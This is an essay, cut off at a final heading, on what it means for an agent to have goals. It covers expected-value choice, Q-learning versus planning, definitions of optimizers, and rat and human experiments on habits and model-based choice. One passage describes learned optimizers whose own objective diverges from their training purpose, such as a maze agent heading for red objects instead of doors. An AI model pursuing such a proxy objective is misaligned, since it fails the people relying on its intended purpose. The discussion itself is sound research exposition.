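# What It Means for an Agent to Have Goals: Choosing Strategies by Their Expected Outcomes

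## What does it mean to choose a strategy by its expected outcome?

People often decide what to do by thinking of a few options, guessing how each would turn out, and choosing the one whose likely result they like best. Decision theorists treat a more precise version of this procedure as the standard for rational choice, and AI researchers write programs that carry it out. Choosing this way is also an obvious candidate for what it means to have a goal, but there is no agreement about this. Some researchers attribute goals to systems that never compare anything, and at least one philosopher denies that programs have goals even when they do little besides compare options.

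The procedure has four parts. The agent has candidate *strategies*, which are courses of action or rules for acting that it could adopt, such as "take the bus" or "take the bus unless the board shows a delay". It has a prediction of each strategy's *outcome*, meaning what will happen if it carries the strategy out. Its *criterion* is whatever in the agent ranks those outcomes as better or worse and thereby guides the choice. Finally, a rule picks a strategy based on that ranking, and the simplest such rule is to take the one with the highest-ranked outcome.

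Most predictions are uncertain, so a strategy's score has to account for several possible outcomes. The usual score is the strategy's *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

EV(s) = Σ P(o | s) × V(o)

Here P(o | s) is the probability of outcome o if the agent adopts strategy s, V(o) is the value that the criterion gives to o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising this quantity as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing well for whatever ends one has. Decision theorists call V a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. They have also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, known together as *coherence*, chooses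 as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. This doesn't show that the person actually calculates expected utilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman has to get to a job interview. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth nothing, and she measures fares and effort on the same scale. She can take the bus, take a taxi or cycle.

| Strategy | Chance of being on time | Cost | Score | Score if punctuality is worth 200 | Score during a bus strike |
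|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.70 (0.20 in the strike) | 2 | 68 | 138 | 18 |
| Taxi | 0.95 | 30 | 65 | 160 | 65 |
| Bicycle | 0.75 | 15 | 60 | 135 | 60 |

On an ordinary day the bus scores 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68 and she takes it. If the interview is for a job she badly wants, punctuality is worth twice as much to her. The taxi's extra 25 percentage points of reliability are then worth 50 instead of 25, and the taxi still costs only 28 more than the bus, so she takes the taxi. If the value of punctuality is back at 100 but a strike cuts the bus's chance of being on time to 0.2, she also takes the taxi, although she wants the same things as on the ordinary day.

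Her neighbour has an interview in the same building and takes the bus because he always does. He is acting out of *habit*, which means that the situation triggers an act because it worked there before, regardless of how much its outcome matters now. He would still take the bus if the job mattered twice as much, and he would still wait at the stop during the strike. On an ordinary day they both take the bus, so an observer couldn't tell which of them had compared the options.

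An agent that chooses by expected outcomes responds to changes in its criterion and its predictions, whereas a habit persists until new experience weakens it. Researchers call behaviour *goal-directed* when it depends on which outcomes the agent expects from it and how the agent values them, though accounts differ on what this requires. The contrast works as a test only if the agent knows about the change. If the woman has not heard about a strike, she will wait at the bus stop just as her neighbour does. The change also has to be big enough to reorder the options. She keeps taking the bus until punctuality is worth more than 112 or the bus's chance of being on time falls below 0.67, so a single failure to switch is weak evidence of habit.

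Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of sensitivity to define agency in *Discovering Agents*. Agents, roughly, are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It lands in the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, a mouse that knows this goes left. If instead the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four, it should also head left, this time in order to land on the right. They contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the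 flow of water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so they do not count it as an agent.

The line between criterion and prediction is less sharp than the interview suggests, because it depends on how the outcome is described. In Kenton and colleagues' diagram, the outcome is the mouse's position, so moving the cheese changes what each position is worth. If the outcome were described as "eats the cheese", the same move would change a prediction instead. An experimenter who wants to vary only one of the two must first choose how to describe the outcome.

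The word "goal" suggests something simpler than a list of numbers. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agent Design Space*, reserves it for a proposition that the agent wants to be true, either in some final state (Sam has his coffee) or in every state along the way (no mess on the floor). Richer preferences involve trade-offs. They can be ordinal, where only the ranking matters, or cardinal, where the size of the differences matters too. Choosing how to get to the interview requires cardinal preferences. If the woman's only criterion were to be on time, she would always take the taxi, because it is the most reliable option. And if we knew only that she prefers being punctual to being late and a cheap trip to an expensive one, we couldn't say whether she should take the taxi or the bus.

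### Reward, policy and world model

AI researchers have terms for some of these parts. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation; *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it over the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Everything that acts has a policy in this sense, including the neighbour, whose policy puts probability 1 on taking the bus. A policy therefore describes what a system does, but not how it arrives at that behaviour. A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what follows from an act, and *planning* means using a world model to compare strategies before acting. *Reward* is a number that a learning system receives after each act. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the system's policy to increase the total reward.

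Reward can shape behaviour with or without planning, and the philosopher Butlin (2022) describes an algorithm of each kind in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. R-Max, the one that plans, learns two tables. The first records which situation to expect after each act, and the second records how much reward to expect in each situation. R-Max then works through the possible sequences of acts up to a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first act of the most rewarding sequence. All four parts of the procedure can be identified in R-Max: the sequences are the candidates, the first table is used to predict their outcomes, the second is used to score them, and the algorithm chooses the sequence with the highest total.

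Q-learning has no table of consequences. It stores a single number for each act in each situation, an estimate of all the reward that will follow, and after each act it shifts that number in the direction of an error term:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the act just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best act in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later reward. Over many rounds, a reward also raises the stored values of the earlier acts that led to it, so an act that brings no immediate reward can still end up with a high value.

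Suppose a Q-learner that travels to interviews has settled on values of 68 for the bus and 65 for the taxi, and each trip moves the relevant value a tenth of the way towards the reward received. An announcement of the strike changes neither value. The learner takes the bus, arrives late and receives a reward of −2, which lowers the bus to 61, so it switches to the taxi only for the next interview. If instead the value of punctuality doubles, the next punctual bus ride brings a reward of 198, which raises the bus from 68 to 81 and leaves the taxi at 65. The learner then prefers the bus more strongly, even though the taxi is now better, and it will discover this only if it happens to try the taxi. A planner with the right figures would have switched to the taxi as soon as it heard the news.

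### Optimizers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to say what must happen inside a system for it to pursue a goal. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. *Internal search* here means generating several candidates inside the system and keeping the one that scores best. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, such as a wanted outcome, and that the system uses as such. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its effects.

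A bottle cap very reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for a way to do so. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues took the example from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan argues against a definition on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. That definition would make the cap an optimiser of water in bottles. Filan admits that a defender can answer that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap, so he adds the example of his own liver, which has no such simple description. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, even though he would die and the balance would suffer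 if the liver stopped working. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave him richer, so the definition would count it as an optimiser too.

The definition is looser than the four-part procedure in one way and stricter in another. It does not require predictions about the world. A training algorithm that searches through the weights of a neural network counts as an optimizer, and it can score candidates by trying them on data. The definition does, however, require an explicitly represented objective function. Someone who ranks outcomes by a feeling she could never write down is choosing by outcomes, but whether she has such a function depends on facts about her brain. Hubinger and colleagues think that humans do have one. They also concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

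The definition clearly separates a criterion that the agent uses from a purpose that somebody else has for it. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, every AI system has a purpose, because somebody optimized it to do something, but it has a goal only if it optimizes for something itself. Engineers optimize image classifiers for a low error rate, for example, but the classifiers generally don't optimize anything. When a trained system does have its own criterion, that criterion can differ from the system's purpose. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently head for a red object instead of a door.

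*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists four kinds of purpose for deployed systems: training objectives, deployment objectives, institutional objectives and users' actual intentions. Any of these may differ from the others. "The goal of the chatbot" can refer to any of the four, or to a fifth if the system has a criterion of its own. It is easy to mistake the training objective for the system's own criterion, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) explicitly warns that training a system with reward does not establish that the system maximises that reward in use.

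### Mechanism, behaviour or history

Hubinger and Filan hold that whether a system has a goal depends on its internal mechanism. Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a model that pursues an internal objective and a model made up of rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation, as the woman and her neighbour do on the day of the strike. Someone who has seen only the training behaviour cannot tell which model they have. Hubinger therefore wants a definition in terms of internals, so that researchers can ask how likely training is to produce each kind of model. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of this kind for arbitrary systems. Filan later wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, no one had produced the definition his post called for.

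Others define an agent's goals by its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* means predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that any system we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. Filan objects that such a definition fails once we have the system's source code and can compute its behaviour directly. That seems too quick, since a pattern in behaviour still exists when someone finds a second way to predict it. A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse running towards cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just not to be hungry. The woman in the taxi might want to be punctual, to get the job, or to pay her rent, and all three goals predict that she takes the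 taxi. Rajcic and Søgaard think that examining a system's internals raises the same problem, and conclude that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively.

For Butlin, whether a system has a goal depends on the history that produced it. A heart has a function, because natural selection kept hearts that pump blood, but it has no goals. A system has a goal only if its outputs come from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how present outputs contribute to later reward. Q-learning qualifies, even though it predicts no outcomes. A program that plans with a world model supplied by its programmers does not qualify, because it has learned nothing. Hubinger and colleagues, however, treat planning algorithms as a standard case of an optimizer. Some of this disagreement may be about terminology, since Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a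 goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed rather than habitual way.

Suppose engineers train a game-playing system by reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so that it can learn nothing more. Butlin counts it as an agent because of how it came to play as it does. Kenton and colleagues generally do not, because a frozen policy will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. On their account, the agent is the system together with its training process. Suppose someone then trains a second network to copy the first by showing it the first one's move for each position. If the copy plays the same way, anyone who judges by behaviour has to reach the same conclusion about both networks. Hubinger and colleagues would want to see what each network computes. Butlin holds that the original has a goal and the copy has none.

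## How can an experiment show that an act was chosen for its outcome?

Psychologists who watch a rat press a lever that delivers food have the same problem as the observer at the bus stop, because the rat presses and eats whether it is acting for the food or out of habit. To find out which, experimenters change something that should matter only to an animal that acts for the outcome, and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

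In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two requirements that determine what the experimenter has to change. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) calls them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An act meets the *belief criterion* if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the act causes the outcome, and the *desire criterion* if it depends on the animal's wanting the outcome now. An act has to meet both, because a rat has no reason to press unless it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it. In the four-part procedure, the belief criterion concerns the agent's predictions, and the desire criterion concerns how the agent ranks the outcomes it predicts.

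These requirements are deliberately strict. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) argues that people can too easily attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything, even sunflowers that turn towards the light. It argues that nobody should take such explanations literally until scientists can state the conditions under which they would reject them.

### Spoiling the food

The usual test of the desire criterion is *outcome devaluation*, in which the experimenter makes the outcome less attractive without changing the connection between act and outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.

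Adams and Dickinson then turned each rat against one of the foods. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the method in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The rats ate sucrose pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, they ate fewer pellets. The experimental group acquired an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group to the free food.

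Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but this no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

The control group matters because illness might make a rat sluggish, or wary of the place where it used to eat. That would reduce pressing in both groups, since all the rats had been ill and had learned to dislike something they used to eat. The comparison would still be unfair if one group's aversion were stronger, so Adams and Dickinson made the foods available again in a further test and confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong.

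The missing food matters even more, because it keeps the rats from learning during the test that pressing now has a bad result. If each press had still delivered a pellet, a rat acting purely from habit would have pressed, got a pellet that now disgusted it, and pressed a little less the next time, much as the Q-learner in the bus example lowered its value for the bus after arriving late. Within a few minutes it would have looked just like a rat that had thought ahead. Rats gradually give up when the food stops coming, but this happens in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. The rats in the experimental group had to combine two facts they had learned at different times, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now nasty. A Q-learner can't do this, because nothing that happens between training and test changes its value for pressing.

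Experiments of this kind are often small. One reported by Balleine and colleagues used 16 thirsty rats, which had to perform two acts in a fixed order to get sucrose solution, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse. On average, they performed each act between 5.5 and 6.9 times a minute. Eight rats received the injection straight after this session, and the other eight received it six hours later. Earlier experiments had found that an injection after this delay did not reduce the sucrose's value. In a half-hour test without sucrose the next day, the first eight performed the second act significantly less often than the others (F(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ in how often they performed the first act.

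Many laboratories now teach each rat two acts that earn two different foods. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the rats had an hour of free access to 15 g of one food and then ten minutes in which both acts were possible and neither earned anything. In a second test the researchers devalued the other food. Each rat therefore serves as its own control, since a tired or generally less hungry rat should do less of both acts. Afterwards the rats could eat both foods freely, so that the researchers could check that the hour of feeding had worked. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives a simple score for such a test:

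(valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

A rat that presses 60 times for the food it still wants and 20 times for the other food scores 0.5, and a rat that presses both levers equally scores 0. The effect can be large. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports that rats clearly favoured the lever for the still-valued food in the first five minutes, before any food was available (F(1,27) = 26.33), whether or not they had previously been exposed to cocaine.

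### Changing what the act causes

Devaluation leaves the belief criterion untested. For that, experimenters use *contingency degradation*, which changes what the act causes and leaves the value of the food alone. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10 per cent of the short intervals in which it presses and in none of the others. The difference that pressing makes is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

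The experimenter now also gives pellets in 10 per cent of the intervals without a press. Food still follows a press as often as before, but ΔP is 0 and the rat could get just as much food by sitting still. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of how the brain controls such behaviour, animals press less after this kind of change. The review concludes from this that they track the association between act and outcome and use it to choose.

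A drop in pressing when pellets also come free shows that the rat is sensitive to what its act achieves, but a devaluation effect is stronger evidence that the rat predicts the result. The rat receives the free pellets over many intervals, so it has time to learn from them. A Q-learner would gradually raise the value it assigns to waiting until it matched the value it assigns to pressing. Since pressing takes some effort, the Q-learner would end up waiting, without predicting any outcome. Free pellets can also make a rat less hungry, in which case the value of the pellets has changed too.

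The same doubt applies to withholding the reward. *Effort, timing and choice* (2026), which studies how dopamine drugs affect rats' willingness to work, describes sensitivity to extinction and to devaluation as defining features of goal-directed behaviour. When lever presses stopped producing food, its 15 rats pressed much less over the first two days and hardly at all by the third. But a habit would also have had enough time to weaken over two days of unrewarded pressing.

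A harsher change is the *omission schedule*, under which the act cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that learned that a small visual signal came before food and started to peck at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The bird pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. Once the pecking stopped, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

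Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who had criticised the two criteria, thought that this behaviour might still be rational. Chicks in an experiment of this type reached their food bowl about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson answer that the pigeon resumes pecking after trials on which it held back and was fed, so the food it gets by not pecking restores the pecking. An animal that was learning what its pecks cause would learn from those trials to keep holding back.

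Animals do cut back on some other acts when those acts prevent or delay a reward. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice pressed a lever to have a laser stimulate dopamine cells in their brains. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that stimulation came every ten seconds unless a mouse pressed, and each press delayed it by 15 seconds. All the mice cut down their pressing over three sessions. The pigeon, by contrast, kept pecking because the signal drew it, so an experimenter can't assume that an animal is working for a reward just because it keeps doing something when the reward is present.

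### Other ways to pass the test

The pigeon's behaviour is Pavlovian, meaning it depends on a learned link between a signal and food, not between an act and food. Such a link can also make an act sensitive to devaluation. If a rat approaches the food tray because things near it remind the rat of sucrose, it will approach less eagerly once it dislikes sucrose, even if it does not know what its movements bring about.

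This seems to have happened in the experiment with the chain and the lever, where illness reduced the second act, which came just before the sucrose, but not the first. In a further experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill after sucrose and then let half of them taste it again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first act but not the second. They conclude that a Pavlovian process influences acts close to the food, and that acts further away depend on the value the animal has learned from eating it. If they are right, the act that responds more readily to devaluation is less likely to have been chosen for its outcome.

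The design of the cage can affect the results. In earlier studies from the same group, rats had to push a flap to reach the food tray. Changing the rats' hunger or thirst affected how often they pushed the flap but did not directly affect how often they pressed the lever. After the researchers removed the flap, the same kind of change directly affected lever pressing. Robert Rescorla had found that pairing food with illness once was enough to reduce lever pressing and chain pulling. This seemed to contradict the other results, but his apparatus had no flap either.

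Giving each of two acts its own food doesn't entirely solve this problem, since each lever can become a signal for its food. Using the same object for both acts helps. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals*, people tilt a single vending machine left for one reward and right for another. Being drawn to the machine, or put off by it, can't explain why someone tilts it left rather than right.

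A rat could also pass the devaluation test without considering its options. Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018), in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, discuss a mechanism in which thinking of an outcome directly activates the movement that usually produces it, as when someone thinks of the light coming on and reaches for the switch. On this account, thinking of pellets sets off pressing in a rat. If an aversion stops the rat from thinking of pellets in this way, it presses less.

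De Wit and Dickinson contrast this with accounts in which the agent starts with the possible acts and then considers what each would lead to. Only the second process fits the first section's definition of choosing a strategy by its expected outcome. But both involve a representation of the outcome, and both could produce the same drop in pressing. I think the devaluation test therefore shows that the outcome's current value affects the act, but not how it does so.

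### Long training

If habits exist, practice should produce them. Adams reported this effect in 1982. Rats with moderate training pressed less after devaluation, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, say that a long series of studies has replicated this result, and they use it to check their model of how animals switch between habitual and goal-directed control.

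Dickinson's explanation is that a well-trained rat presses at such a steady, high rate that it seldom experiences a period without pressing and without food, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes. This would also explain why experimenters find habits more easily when food becomes available at intervals than when it is given after a certain number of presses. Under the interval rule, pressing faster produces little extra food.

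But long training doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, and several later experiments found the same. Practice can evidently make rats insensitive to devaluation, but the number of presses alone doesn't determine when.

### When behaviour doesn't change

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has been devalued may be acting from habit, or it may not have learned that the food is worth less. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to value sucrose solution differently, and concludes that they have no goal when they press as before. The switch to thirst does change their pressing if they have previously had the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine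 and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, likewise found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in that state. In some experiments that paired sucrose with illness once, lever pressing fell only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again.

The devaluation may also be too small to change behavior. *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (Eder, 2016) reports that signals for a food stopped prompting people to seek it once the food had become unpleasant. If people keep seeking a food after a milder devaluation, it may only be because the food is still worth having.

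*Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compared rats that had become ill after the reward with rats that had not. After long training, the illness had no significant effect on unrewarded pressing in any of the three groups tested (P = 0.35, 0.85 and 0.66). This result fits a habit, but a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference, particularly in a small experiment.

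Evidence from the brain strengthens the case for habits beyond what these null results show alone. *Human and Rodent Homologies in Action Control* (Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reviews work that traces goal-directed and habitual acts to different learning processes. These processes depend on corresponding networks of cortex and striatum in rodents and humans.

### Habits in people

People pass the devaluation test fairly easily. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, 14 people learned which stimuli led to which outcomes, and the researchers then devalued one outcome. In the first ten test trials, with no outcomes delivered, people chose the stimulus for the devalued outcome less often than at the end of training (p = 0.008). Valentin and colleagues reported a similar result in 2007.

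Researchers have found it much harder to make people fail this test. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported a human version of Adams's result, in which people with more training kept responding for a food after they had eaten their fill of it. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues described five unsuccessful attempts to create habits through long training. In one of their tasks, people learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks to one wrist or the other. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Someone with a habit should keep responding to the signal for that wrist. Pool and colleagues (2022) ran a study across several laboratories and also found that the amount of training had no overall effect.

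These failures don't show that people lack habits. The shock test had only nine trials, three for each signal, so it could easily miss a weak habit. And someone who has just heard that a wrist is disconnected can stop and think before responding, which may override an existing habit.

Time pressure makes it harder to tell whether a mistake comes from habit. In *General Habit Propensity Relates to the Sensation Seeking Subdomain of Impulsivity*, people saw six animals, two of them crossed out as no longer worth anything, and then a series of closed boxes for one second each. They had to press a key for boxes that held a valuable animal and hold back for the others. A separate test without the time limit checked whether they knew which key went with which animal, since a person who has forgotten this will make mistakes even without a habit. Still, one second may be too short to recall what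 is in a box and whether it was crossed out, so a mistake could come from slow planning instead.

The kind of mistake people make is more informative. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise a set of responses for several days and then changed which responses were correct. People learned the new responses easily, but often produced the old ones when they had to respond very quickly. If slow planning were the only cause, they would have guessed rather than favoured the old responses. Hardwick and colleagues changed the correct responses rather than the value of an outcome, so this is not a devaluation test, but it suggests that a person can have a habit and still choose by outcomes whenever there is time.

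## How do people search among possible strategies?

Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent compared its options, so researchers needed another way to study how agents choose. They built a task in which the two kinds of algorithm described in the first section choose differently. They call a choice *model-based* if it relies on values calculated with a world model, and *model-free* if it relies on stored values learned from past rewards.

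### Two ways to value an act

Imagine a game with two stages. The player first picks symbol A or symbol B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each of which sometimes pays a coin. The player currently thinks the better option on each screen pays half the time and the other a fifth of the time.

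A model-based player uses each result to update only the second-stage option that produced it:

V(option) ← V(option) + α[r − V(option)]

Here r is 1 for a coin and 0 for no coin, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the way that the estimate moves towards the latest result. Before the next choice, the player works out the value of each symbol from the best option on each screen:

V(A) = 0.7 × V(pink) + 0.3 × V(blue)

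V(B) = 0.3 × V(pink) + 0.7 × V(blue)

A model-free player ignores the 70 and the 30 per cent. This player keeps a stored value for each symbol and moves it towards whatever came at the end of the round:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α[r − Q(A)]

Suppose α is 0.5 and both symbols have a stored value of 0.5. The player picks A, reaches the blue screen, which follows A only 30% of the time, takes the better option there and wins a coin. The model-free player raises A's value to 0.75 and picks it again. The model-based player raises the blue option's value to 0.75, which makes A worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B worth 0.675. This player switches to B because it leads to the blue screen more often.

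| Last round, after choosing A | Model-free value of A and B | Model-based value of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, coin | 0.75 and 0.50: stay | 0.675 and 0.575: stay |
| Usual screen, no coin | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.325 and 0.425: switch |
| Rare screen, coin | 0.75 and 0.50: stay | 0.575 and 0.675: switch |
| Rare screen, no coin | 0.25 and 0.50: switch | 0.425 and 0.325: stay |

The players part ways only after a rare transition, so those rounds carry the evidence.

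### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people play 201 rounds of this game in a brain scanner. The first symbols were Tibetan characters, and people had two seconds for each choice. They knew that each character usually led to one particular screen but had to find out which. Each second-stage option's chance of giving a coin drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so there was always something new to learn.

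A coin made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free rule predicts (p < 10⁻⁸). But the effect of a coin also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected if people were using the 70 and 30 per cent probabilities (p < 5 × 10⁻⁵). Of the 17 people, 14 showed a clear effect of reward, 10 showed a clear sign of using the transitions, and 7 showed both.

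Daw and colleagues then fitted an algorithm that computes both kinds of value and chooses by a weighted average of them. The median weight on the model-based values was 39 per cent, and the middle half of the group had weights between 29 and 59 per cent. The algorithm blends the values in the same proportion on every round, so the median is not the share of rounds on which people planned, although a person who alternated between planning and habit might well produce a similar figure.

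The fitted algorithm also used a more general model-free rule than the one above. Kool and colleagues (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write out this family of rules, which for the first choice amounts to

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α[Q(b) − Q(A)] + αλ[r − Q(b)]

where b is the option taken at the second stage and λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the Q(b) terms cancel and only the coin matters. If λ is 0, the first choice learns only from what b was worth before the coin appeared, and the coin reaches A in a later round, after it has raised b. The median λ in Daw and colleagues' data was 0.57, so people seemed to do some of each. Neither version uses the transition probabilities.

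*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original task gave people no real incentive to be model-based. Someone who saw that thinking ahead earned hardly any extra coins had good reason not to bother, so the 39 per cent does not establish a limit on what people can do. The paper also uses data from a newer version of the task in which planning pays better.

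### Players who misunderstand the game

The mixed result also depends on the assumption that people had the right world model. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) challenged this assumption. In a later essay with almost the same title, they recount finding that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither strategy could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about magic carpets or spaceships, which gave a reason for the rare transitions.

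Among the 45 people who played the two story versions, the median model-based weight was 0.76 for the magic carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships. It was 0.39 in Daw and colleagues' data and 0.27 among the 206 people who played the abstract version in Kool and colleagues' study. The story versions had the same probabilities and the same trade-off between effort and accuracy as Daw and colleagues' game, so greater rewards for planning are unlikely to explain the higher weights.

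Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated players who always plan but misunderstand the game. One learns quickly after common transitions (α = 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (α = 0.2), as someone might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. With the starting values used above, a coin after a common transition puts A ahead of B by 0.16, while a coin after a rare transition puts B ahead by only 0.04. Averaged over both cases, a coin favours repeating the first choice. The standard analysis treats this as the mark of model-free learning, so it classified this pure planner as a mixture.

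The simulation shows that a planner who is confused about the task could look like someone acting from habit. A detail of the spaceship data suggests that some people really were confused in this way. The first stage could show different displays that meant the same thing, and a value stored for one display should not carry over to another. But reward had about as large an effect when the display changed as when it stayed the same. Feher da Silva and Hare state their conclusion in the title of their 2020 paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*.

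That conclusion is probably too strong. Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment with the story instructions. They confirmed that clearer instructions make choices more model-based, but reward still had a significant effect, even when they excluded the few people who had failed questions about the rules. In a second group, each symbol stayed in a fixed place and so always went with the same key. The effect of reward was somewhat larger there, as expected if part of it comes from a learned link between seeing a symbol and pressing a key. With 59 people in each group, though, this difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

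Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake model-free players for planners. Feher da Silva and Hare's *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that small changes to the task's design can make purely model-free players produce the pattern that researchers usually take as evidence of planning. A researcher who changes the design therefore has to simulate both strategies again before interpreting players' choices.

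### Learning the game without being told

Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out for themselves how their actions lead to results. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave people a simpler version of the task and told them almost nothing about it. Participants saw four circles. Choosing the upper or the lower one lit up a particular side circle 80 per cent of the time, and that circle sometimes paid money. Participants played 1,200 rounds in four sessions on a single day.

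At first, the 67 healthy volunteers behaved as the simple model-free rule predicts. By the third session, only 10 showed significant signs of model-based choice. The researchers then explained the game to 41 of the remaining 57, and 21 of these became model-based in the fourth session, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation. Haste does not seem to explain why so few people were model-based earlier, because only 3 of 20 people were model-based before the explanation in a slower version with enforced pauses.

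People had learned more than was evident from their choices. Even in the first session, they pressed the key for the side circle in about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so at some level they already expected the usual circle. People can evidently use a predictive model to prepare a movement without using it to plan, which requires comparing options and choosing between them based on the model's predictions.

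Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also checked whether these volunteers were planning with a wrong model, as Feher da Silva and Hare might argue, since nobody had told them the rules. They tested three wrong models, and each fitted the choices worse than the ordinary strategies did. This makes it less likely that apparent habits in these experiments are just confusion, though people may have had other mistaken ideas. The study also shows that an explanation of a minute or two can change how people choose in a way that 900 rounds of practice did not.

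### Predictions stored in advance

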